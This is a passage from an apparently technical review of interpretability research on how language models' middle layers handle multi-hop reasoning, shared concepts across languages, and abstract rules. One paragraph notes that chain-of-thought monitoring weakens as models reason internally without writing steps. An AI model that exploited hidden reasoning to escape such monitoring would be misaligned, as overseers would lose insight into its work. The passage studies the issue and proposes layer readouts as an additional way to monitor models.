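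Gurnee and colleagues then asked which part of an activation represents the bridge entity. On 90 prompts, they separated each concept's representation into its J-space component, which a few J-lens vectors can describe, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed 61% of the answers, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space fixed, only 6% of the answers changed. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the J-space before reaching the output.

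This result is striking because the J-space component makes up only a small part of an activation. But the prompts concern bridge entities that people can easily put into words, so a model could still handle other kinds of intermediate information without using concepts the J-lens can name.

### A calculation with three steps

Arithmetic is a useful comparison because a model is less likely to have memorised the answer to an unusual expression. For

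$$(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$$

the first step gives 21, the second gives 42 and the last gives 49. In the J-lens readout, these three numbers surfaced in that order.

We would expect this sequence if the model performed the operations one after another in successive layers. A direct association from the expression to 49 would not explain why 21 and 42 appeared first. But the sequence alone does not show that the model computed 42 from the 21 in the readout. Testing that would require changing the 21 and checking whether the later numbers changed to match. We also can't tell from one calculation how often models work this way, or how many steps they can fit into their layers.

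### The answer before the bridge

With facts about the real world, a correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning in steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find her birth year, 1984, and then the host country. It could also answer "United States" because that country and the actress often appear together in its training text. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

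Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the hop-by-hop account more directly in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They note that most earlier evidence came from two-hop questions, often with fixed templates or made-up facts, and from models fine-tuned on such questions. They also cite a study in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

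The researchers tested GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3-8B, which has 32, on questions with two to four hops. To study how the models reach correct answers, they selected questions where a model answered both the full question and each of its single facts correctly. They then applied Patchscopes at every layer to the last token of the subject and the last token of the question, and recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable.

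The averages below compare the bridge entities at the subject with the final answer at the end of the question. The table lists multiple bridge entities in hop order.

| Model and hops | First readable layer, bridge entities | First readable layer, final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60, 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37, 3.59, 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3-8B, two | 4.61 | 10.11 |
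| Llama 3-8B, three | 4.08, 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3-8B, four | 5.61, 5.59, 4.06 | 4.24 |

Both models followed the expected order on two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable more than a layer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. If the first bridge entity did not exist anywhere in the model until layer 5, an answer at layer 4 could not depend on it.

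The averages are less clear for the other longer questions. On three-hop questions, Llama's answer came after the first bridge entity but before the second, while GPT-J's came only 0.19 of a layer before the second. On four-hop questions, GPT-J's answer came after all three bridge entities, but only 42 of these questions met the selection criteria for GPT-J, so that average may be unreliable. Liu and colleagues also counted question by question, and report that inversions became more common with more hops and did not come from a few extreme cases.

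The apparent order also depends on which token position we examine. In Llama's two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.61 at the subject but only at layer 11.81 at the end of the question, after the answer became readable at layer 10.11. Looking only at the last token, we would see an inversion even for two hops. But the model can work out the bridge entity at the subject and then use attention to bring the result to the last token, so the bridge entity does not have to become readable there before the answer does.

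### Recall in parallel

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues propose that a model retrieves many possibly relevant facts at once and later selects among them. This extends Geva and colleagues' account of single facts, in which MLPs add a subject's attributes to its representation and attention extracts the one that completes the prompt.

In the extended account, the model recalls facts both across layers and across positions. At a given position, the MLPs in successive layers add facts from successive hops, much as in the hop-by-hop account. Meanwhile, at other positions, the model recalls facts suggested by the words those positions have received so far. Some of these facts may belong to the final hop, even if the model has not yet identified the entities in between. Attention in deeper layers then selects the answer from all the recalled facts.

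A question might ask for the continent of the country where a novel's author was born. The word "continent" limits the answer to a few options, and an early association with the novel might favour Europe. The model could therefore begin to represent "Europe" before it has identified the author or the country. Liu and colleagues compare such early recall to intuition. Deeper layers may confirm or replace the guess.

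They tested the influence of early recall by adding noise to the subject in one run, then copying individual activations from that run into a normal one. The effect of an activation at position $i$ and layer $l$ is the drop in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,l)}(o)$$

This method reverses Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which restored a clean activation in a noisy run. If the answer's probability falls from 60% to 45%, the activation has an effect of 15 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that early-layer activations near the end of the question influenced the answer, especially in the weaker model and on questions with more hops. In deeper layers, attention mattered for extracting the answer.

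The experiment shows that information about the subject reaches the end of the question early and affects the output, but not what that information is. Because the noise affects everything the model derives from the subject, the copied activation could be missing the subject's name or a bridge entity rather than an early guess at the answer. Swapping one specific entity would distinguish these possibilities better.

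Liu and colleagues also found some evidence for hop-by-hop recall. After they filtered out unreliable Patchscopes descriptions, entities from later hops still tended to become readable in deeper layers at the subject's position. The vectors there also gradually became less similar to those for the early single-hop questions and more similar to those for the later ones. The researchers therefore treat hop-by-hop recall as a common pattern but not a necessary one.

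### How far the results conflict

The two 2026 studies found the same order on two-hop questions. Anthropic's swaps covered only two-hop prompts, while Liu and colleagues found inversions only on longer ones. A model may work through two facts in order and still rely on associations when a question has four hops, particularly if it has too few layers to complete every lookup.

The models also differ greatly. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and dates from 2021, and Llama 3-8B is far weaker than the Claude models. Early recall influenced the weaker of the two open models more, so we might expect it to matter even less in a frontier model. But no one has compared all these models on the same questions.

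Differences between the methods could by themselves reverse the order. The R-lens, for example, showed some concepts more than ten layers before the J-lens did, while the main inversion in Llama is a gap of only 1.37 layers, about 4% of its depth. The model may therefore have computed the first bridge entity well before Patchscopes could detect it.

Bridge entities that span several tokens are especially easy to miss. Even the method that Gong and colleagues designed for such concepts often failed to find them. If the final answer is a common one-token word and the bridge is an obscure name, a reader can easily find the answer before the bridge.

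Patchscopes can also detect an entity at too early a layer, since its second run may retrieve facts itself. Liu and colleagues filtered their results partly because descriptions from shallow layers can match an entity by accident, and Llama's four-hop inversion remained after filtering. But the filters compare sentences, so they cannot show whether the original run or the second one retrieved the fact.

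For these reasons, the swap results are stronger evidence for the use of a bridge entity than layer-order inversion is against it. The inversion still counts against a strict version of the hop-by-hop account, in which every bridge entity must appear before anything related to the answer. Researchers could investigate the remaining disagreement by swapping each bridge entity in three- and four-hop questions. Replacing the first bridge entity should change the final answer to match if the model mainly follows the chain, but should often leave the answer unchanged if the model mainly relies on early associations.

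### Knowing both facts is not enough

The sample sizes in Liu and colleagues' study also reveal how often models fail to combine facts they know. If we take only the questions for which a model knew every single fact, the share of full questions it answered correctly was:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3-8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

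Even Llama failed on two-fifths of the two-hop questions. Its success rate may overstate its ability to combine facts, since some correct answers could come from shortcuts.

Made-up facts allow a stricter test, because a model cannot have learned a shortcut between them from ordinary text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on such facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models could not combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. They can therefore do some genuine two-hop reasoning, but learning two facts separately doesn't guarantee that they can combine them.

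Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small model that they trained from scratch. It had eight layers and learned facts about arbitrary symbols. One fact might be that relation $r_1$ leads from A to B, and another that $r_2$ leads from B to C. A two-hop question gives the model A, $r_1$ and $r_2$ in that order, and the correct answer is C.

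The model saw every single fact during training. Zhang and colleagues divided these facts into two groups and also gave the model two-hop examples built from the first group. We can call facts in this group practised, because the model had used facts like them in chains. It had met the facts in the other group only on their own. The researchers then tested new combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
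|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The model could learn to combine a new first fact with a second fact only if it had already been trained to use the second fact as part of a chain. Otherwise, further training did not help, even though the model could recall the second fact when asked directly.

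### Layers that learned only to pass on the answer

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the two hops took place. By layer 5, the bridge entity B was highly likely at the position of $r_1$. After that layer, the answer C became more likely at the position of $r_2$. The first five layers seemed to find the bridge entity, and the upper layers the answer.

They next checked whether the model represented B the same way whichever fact led to it. They took the layer-5 vector for B from a different single fact, such as one leading from D to B, and inserted it into the two-hop run. If the upper layers could use this vector, the model should still answer correctly. Early in training, it usually did not. Vectors from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new questions made from two practised facts. Vectors from unpractised facts began to work later,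 as performance improved on questions with an unpractised first fact.

As a control, the researchers replaced the vector with noise. Performance dropped, so the model was using the bridge entity's position. They also replaced the activation for the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that the model could not succeed by using an answer already stored there.

By the end of training, the first hop worked well even for unpractised facts, but a problem remained in the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact such as "B, $r_2$", the lower layers can retrieve C at the position of $r_2$, and the upper layers only have to turn the representation of C into the output "C". In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of B and have to look up C themselves, which training on single facts never required.

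To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear map from an intermediate vector to the final one at the same position:

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W h_l$$

For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final vector almost perfectly. For two-hop questions, the map from layer 5 was much less accurate, and maps from the following layers fit better. Those layers were therefore doing more than a linear change of format, as we would expect if attention was bringing B to the position of $r_2$ and the model was still working out C. An experiment that blocked attention led to the same conclusion.

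This differs from Biran and colleagues' explanation. In the small model, the bridge entity appeared at the same depth whether or not the second fact was practised, so a late bridge entity does not explain the difference. There were enough upper layers to use the practised facts, but those layers had not learned to use the others. Adding layers might therefore not help unless training also taught them to perform the second lookup.

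The small model is an extreme case. In a large language model's training data, a common fact appears in many contexts, some of which require combining it with other facts. If Zhang and colleagues are right, these facts should work better as the second step than facts the model learned from isolated statements. This fits the failure to combine two made-up facts. It also fits the success in combining a made-up fact with a real one, at least when the real fact comes second, because the later layers have probably been trained on it more.

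### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers cannot perform a lookup that the lower layers have learned, researchers can either train the upper layers to do it or send the bridge entity back through the lower layers, and Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches.

First, they continued training only layer 5 and above. They presented each unpractised single fact as a pair of internal vectors, one for the entity and one for the relation, instead of the usual tokens. The training included no two-hop examples, but the model improved substantially on the two kinds of question it had been failing. This supports their diagnosis, since they changed the layers they believed were responsible and gave those layers practice in the missing operation. The disadvantage is that the method requires an extra stage of training.

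Their second solution was a looped model, in which the bottom four and top four layers share the same weights. If $F$ is the work of those four layers, the model computes

$$h_1 = F(x), \qquad h_2 = F(h_1)$$

where $x$ is the input. The first pass can turn A and $r_1$ into B, and the second can use the same weights to turn B and $r_2$ into C. The model no longer has to learn each fact in two separate sets of layers. Since the output of the first pass becomes the input of the second, training also pushes the model to represent B in a form that $F$ can use again.

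The looped model learned to answer all four kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also works with newer architectures and real text. A fixed number of passes probably still limits the length of the chain, because each additional hop may require another pass.

Back-patching similarly returns a vector from a later layer to an earlier one, so that the layers in between can process it again. But the model was not trained to take its own later vectors as input, whereas a looped model trains with the repeated pass from the start. That could explain why back-patching needs a suitable combination of layers, while looping can work the same way for every question.

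### Reasoning without writing it down

Small models can fail even when the prompt contains both facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each. In one test, the prompt gave the birth years of three people, then matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The models had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group, without writing any intermediate steps. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the correct answer for Bob is 1987.

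Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the researcher added 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were base models, which had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Allen-Zhu suggests including examples of reasoning early in training, so that the model learns to combine facts while it acquires them.

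The birth years are in the prompt, so these results show that a model can fail to connect two statements even when it doesn't need to retrieve them from its weights. They don't measure the recall of two stored facts. Llama 3-8B's 59% on two-hop questions about known facts is not directly comparable, because that test used real facts and so allowed shortcuts.

Larger models are better at chaining facts. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported results on a new set of questions about facts that models already know. The models had to answer without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon.

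| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

A direct association between Tesla and radon is unlikely, so such questions test the ability to combine facts better than many questions about famous people and countries do. The drop from two to three hops is roughly what we would expect if each extra connection had the same chance of failure. If Gemini makes one connection correctly 60% of the time, it should make two correctly 36% of the time, close to the observed 34%. The same calculation gives about 10% for Opus 4, somewhat above its actual 7%. These estimates are rough because the individual facts also vary in difficulty.

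Progress has not been steady across releases, since Opus 4 did better on this test than the newer Opus 4.5. All these models are now well behind the frontier, and the latest models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. His statement covers problems in general, so we can't infer from it how many facts Mythos 5.2 can chain in one pass.

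Lindsey raises the point because developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, and this may reveal less when a model can work out more internally. He notes that OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading bridge entities from the layers could give developers another source of information if the lens detects them reliably.

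Some of the newest models may also reuse their layers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a news report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", or looping. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats this as a rumour and questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought. If a model does loop, we can no longer tell when a layer acts from its position in the stack. The same layer might find a bridge entity on one pass and look up the final answer on the next, so researchers would have to record the pass as well as the layer.

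## What the middle layers represent

Bridge entities such as "spider" are one kind of content that is neither the current input word nor the next one. Gurnee and colleagues found others in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers and showed words such as "fruit" and "thinking" at other layers. It switched to "edly", the next token, only in the last few layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout at the same fragment changed across layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

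Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared in the readout. However, naming a concept anywhere in the prompt made it appear on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised that rate only slightly. The readout therefore partly reflects what the prompt has recently mentioned.

### How much content is active at once

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active J-lens vectors by rebuilding activations from a growing number of them until one more vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers. The J-space component makes up at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

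A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into a large set of directions, gives some idea of what else the middle layers represent. Excluding directions that only promote the next token, at most about 15% aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors. The others mostly represented syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation.

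The top 25 vectors in the J-lens may represent fewer than 25 ideas. Researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and recorded which ones ranked in the top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The model seems to represent the category through the words that belong to it.

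Where the same lists changed category every 20 words, a category's words stayed in the readout throughout their block, long after the model had read them. They disappeared within a few words of the next category starting. This suggests that content is cleared by a new topic rather than by distance in the text.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the workspace theorists Dehaene and Naccache also think the count of 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens can describe aspects of one thing. They suggest treating the content as a single "state of mind". For comparison, they put human working memory at three or four items.

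Some kinds of content also interfere with each other. When the model had to represent a concept while solving an arithmetic problem, the concept and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, against 29% in a shuffled control. The arithmetic was affected more than the concept, with its answer ranking first in the readout on 72% of trials instead of 95%. Words for citrus fruits and farm animals, however, appeared at the same token about as often as if the two tasks were independent (46% against 53% in the control).

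### Swapping France for China

If the middle layers store concepts in a shared format, one change to a concept should alter everything the model derives from it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts asking for different facts about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. They made the same change for each prompt, swapping the J-lens vectors for France and China at every position across a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

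The full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category and twelve swaps for each kind. The new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials with an ordinary swap, and in 101 with a double-strength swap. If an activation contains 2 units of France and 0.5 of China, an ordinary swap leaves 0.5 of France and 2 of China. A double-strength swap leaves −1 of France and 3.5 of China, a larger difference than in the original activation.

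| Category | Successful swaps, normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

When a swap failed, the original answer usually still ranked first, but the new answer had often moved up. Swaps failed mostly when the source concept was weak beforehand, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in directions that the number tokens' vectors don't capture.

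Unlike "spider" in the two-hop questions, "France" appears in the prompt. The swaps therefore show that many later computations use the same country vector, but they don't show that the model inferred the country.

In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda raises the possibility that the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction that stands for capitals. Swapping France for China would then turn Paris into Beijing by addition, without any lookup. Nanda considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because swaps of a bridge entity took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. In his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity. He suspects that the questions were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris.

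### Is it a shared workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues also looked in the weights for signs of sharing. They applied the next layer's MLP to single directions and compared the size of its output with the size of its output for random directions. For J-lens vectors, the ratio was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For the output directions of individual neurons, it stayed near 1 in all layers.

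Some attention heads also seem to specialise in copying J-lens vectors between positions. When the researchers zeroed the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, the J-lens kept only 67% of its original top 25 tokens at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they zeroed random heads. Zeroing the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, so these heads mainly affect the intermediate content and have little immediate effect on the output.

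The lens may favour such directions because of how it works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens preferentially picks out "coherent" features, which behave like the directions along which small disturbances grow most as they pass through a system. It is less surprising that later layers amplify these directions if the lens selects directions with large downstream effects. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these features form a workspace.

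Dehaene and Naccache consider the flexible reuse of one representation a close match to their theory, in which a workspace makes selected information available to many specialised processors. They also note that the brain's workspace depends on feedback loops and probably on dedicated cells, whereas J-lens vectors are directions in the same units that carry everything else. Successive layers could partly do what the loops do. Anthropic's evidence for separate processors is weaker than its evidence that information is shared, since Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of distinct modules. Butlin and three co-authors, also writing in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

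### What breaks without it

Swaps change one concept at a time, so to see what depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect intermediate content. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

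On two-hop questions, which the intact model answered almost perfectly, heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero. A set of fourteen tasks split sharply:

| Scores barely changed | Scores fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | Two-hop questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
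| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Translating, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The ablation reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace content the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

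The tasks in the two columns differ in format as well as in the reasoning they need. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from given options or copy from the prompt, while most of the others require it to produce its own words. The ablation might therefore hurt the model's ability to find the right words for later in the answer, since the researchers spared only the likely next tokens. The mathematics result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because writing out the working requires more words.

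In ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed far less than the answers to two-hop questions. Ablation affected predictions most when they depended on something the model had to infer from the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic.

### Present but unused

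A concept can appear in the readout without affecting the task. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, then set it different tasks. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
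| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence interrupts the passage) | Yes | Yes |

The model could attend to the original passage in every task, but only the first three answers followed the swapped name. Yet across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens readout about equally often for every task. Seeing "Spanish" in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model is using it.

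A model can also use information that does not appear in the J-lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines in the right places, which requires some record of the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

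The middle layers also contain grammatical information that the model uses without representing it as a word. Past-tense sentences raised the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, even with the probe's J-space component removed, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A lens alone would miss this information.

### English words in a Chinese task

The words in a readout can be in a different language from the text. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger", as well as "Chinese". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 (long).

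In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found English-like intermediate steps when a model processed non-English text. One interpretation is that the model translates its input into English, works in English and translates the result back. Another is that it works with language-neutral concepts that lie closest to English words because English dominates most training data. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a three-stage account, proposed by several studies including Wendler's, in which the model maps the input language to a shared concept space, processes the concepts there and maps the result to the output language. The semantic hub hypothesis extends this idea to other kinds of data, such as code and images. It holds that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations, whatever their form.

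Nanda, in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, explains why the English words in a readout could mislead. The vectors for "big" and 大 probably point in similar directions and differ mainly by a component for the language. English tokens may also have longer vectors because they are more common. If an activation of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with both vectors, and the vectors have lengths of 2 for "big" and 1.5 for 大, the scores are 6 and 4.5. Softmax over these two tokens then gives "big" a probability of 82%, even though the activation points equally towards both. The overlap also complicates the swap, because exchanging "big" for "long" would partly exchange 大 for 长.

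Nanda still thinks the evidence favours English as Sonnet 4.5's default, but he expects Chinese models to use a mixture. He and his collaborators reproduced the readouts and the swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model from Alibaba. They also found Chinese tokens in Qwen's readout for English text. After ambiguous lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the J-lens showed 什么意思 ("what meaning") and then "song" or "poem". When they pushed activations away from this and three similar tokens, the model more often missed puns and rhymes. They call these results preliminary. English has no single token for "what meaning", so the language of a readout may depend on which language has a suitable token.

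Other evidence supports shared concepts more directly. Dumas and colleagues used patching to transfer concepts between prompts in different languages, and *When Meanings Meet* treats their results as causal evidence for language-independent concepts. Grammar also seems to be shared. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that four models reused the same mechanisms for a given grammatical phenomenon across fifteen languages.

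A model whose training data is not mostly English offers a clearer test, since it is less likely to translate everything into English. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that a shared space forms in the middle layers of such models too, and concludes that sharing is a fundamental property of the architecture. This finding does not establish that, because learning several languages at once could also produce a shared space. But the finding makes it unlikely that models in general literally translate text into English. The results fit better with the view that models use shared concepts, which lie near English words in models trained mostly on English.

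*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) cautions that patching the last token one layer at a time shows what information is available at that token in each layer, but not necessarily which components computed it. The same caution applies to Fierro and colleagues' finding that the last token encodes the relation before the language of the answer.

### Better features before the last layer

Researchers can also judge layers by how useful their vectors are for other tasks. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) compared vectors from every layer of models with three architectures on a benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors used to search, group and classify texts. For each architecture, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by at least 2% in average accuracy. This fits the idea that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token and loses some information about the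 text as a whole.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) relates this advantage to compression. It finds that many networks, especially models that generate text one token at a time, develop a bottleneck in the middle layers. It proposes that the bottleneck keeps information relevant to the task and discards unneeded detail.

A common measure of such compression is prompt entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation among a prompt's token vectors that lies along direction $i$, then

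$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the variation among token vectors is spread equally over four directions, the entropy is 2 bits. If 97% of the variation lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Low entropy means that a few directions describe most of the differences between the tokens.

*Does Representation Matter?* reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama 3-8B's intermediate layers and performance on a broad knowledge test. Performance tended to be better when entropy was lower, but the correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance.

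The most compressed layers may not be the best ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that entropy falls towards the middle, reaches its lowest point about 40–60% of the way through, and rises again near the output. But representations separated meanings cleanly only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. Before that, texts that shared words were more likely to have similar representations even when their meanings differed. This qualifies Skean and colleagues' account, but intermediate layers can still have an advantage, since a layer at 75% depth can beat both the most compressed layer and the last one. The result also agrees with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that a word's form shapes its representation at every depth.

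### Rules that do not depend on the words

"Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words, but both follow the pattern ABBA. A layer that represents the two sequences similarly must encode something about how the words are arranged. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to look for abstract rules in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

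A probe was trained to recognise the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, using sequences from one vocabulary, and tested on sequences from the other. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers. CKA, which compares the similarities within two sets of vectors, also showed the closest match between the vocabularies at about that depth. A separate probe for the identity of the visible word became less accurate over the same range. Better recognition of the pattern across vocabularies and weaker recognition of individual words are together stronger evidence of abstraction than either result alone.

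Zhang and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is the number of directions in which neighbouring points vary, while the models solved school mathematics problems. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. The estimated dimension decreased in the middle layers. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the J-lens vectors spread over more dimensions at the start of the middle region. The two results are compatible because the first describes the activations a model produces on a task, while the second describes the directions available for its whole vocabulary.

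To test whether the models need these layers, the researchers scored attention heads by how their activity varied together. A high score meant that pairs of heads jointly carried information that neither carried alone, while a low score meant that they mostly carried the same information. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing them from Gemma 3 12B reduced its accuracy the most, followed by removing random heads, which had a moderate effect, and then removing low-scoring heads. However, the scores are based on the heads' activity on only ten problems, and they use only the length of each head's output, ignoring its direction.

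In 2025, Yang, Campbell and colleagues described a possible mechanism for such rules. In pretrained models, they found some attention heads that convert words into abstract roles such as A and B, others that predict which role comes next, and others that turn that role back into a word.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked why models learn abstract roles instead of memorising which words go where. They trained small models to complete sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. They then computed the average vector for each role at the third token of an example, and replaced one with the other in new examples. If a model relies on abstract roles, it should then follow the opposite pattern.

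More answers flipped when the training was more varied. The share was near zero with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. When every word always had the same role in training, almost no answers flipped, although the model did well on test sequences that kept those roles. The model had learned which role went with which word, and with a small vocabulary it failed when those roles were reversed.

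The same signs of abstract roles appeared in transformers without some of their usual components, and even in plain MLPs. But these models learned only one artificial task, and the heads that computed the roles were in an early layer. Li and Webb's results therefore help explain why training produces abstract rules, but not why large language models represent them most clearly in the middle layers.

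## Turning the middle layers' content into the next token

The middle layers may represent a fruit, a country or an abstract pattern, but a model always outputs one score for each token in its vocabulary. By the last layer, the residual stream therefore has to encode the next token instead of intermediate concepts, and it has to do so in token space, the coordinates that the unembedding uses. Models seem to meet these two conditions at different depths.

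### Returning to token space

We can state the condition on coordinates exactly. The final vector at a position is $h_l$ plus everything that the remaining layers add, so a small change in $h_l$ affects it by

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_l}\sum_{m=l}^{L-1}\left(\text{output of layer } m\right)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the change that the residual stream carries through unaltered. The other term is the remaining layers' response to the change. This response tends to shrink as fewer layers remain and is zero after the last one. The J-lens matrix $J_l$ averages such effects over many texts, so it approaches the identity near the output, apart from a constant factor that normalization cancels. A layer has returned to token space when $J_l$ is close enough to the identity for the unembedding to give sensible scores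 without correction.

This doesn't mean that the vector encodes the next token. If $J_l$ is the identity and the vector encodes oranges, the unembedding gives "orange". In the copying experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-lens readout showed "orange" across a range of layers and switched to "edly", the next token, only in the last few. The J-lens corrects for differences in coordinates, so the switch was a change of content. In the same model, the logit lens and J-lens begin to agree at about 62% depth, but next-token accuracy jumps only at about 92%, where the motor region begins. Between these depths, the model seems to represent intermediate content in roughly the output's coordinates.

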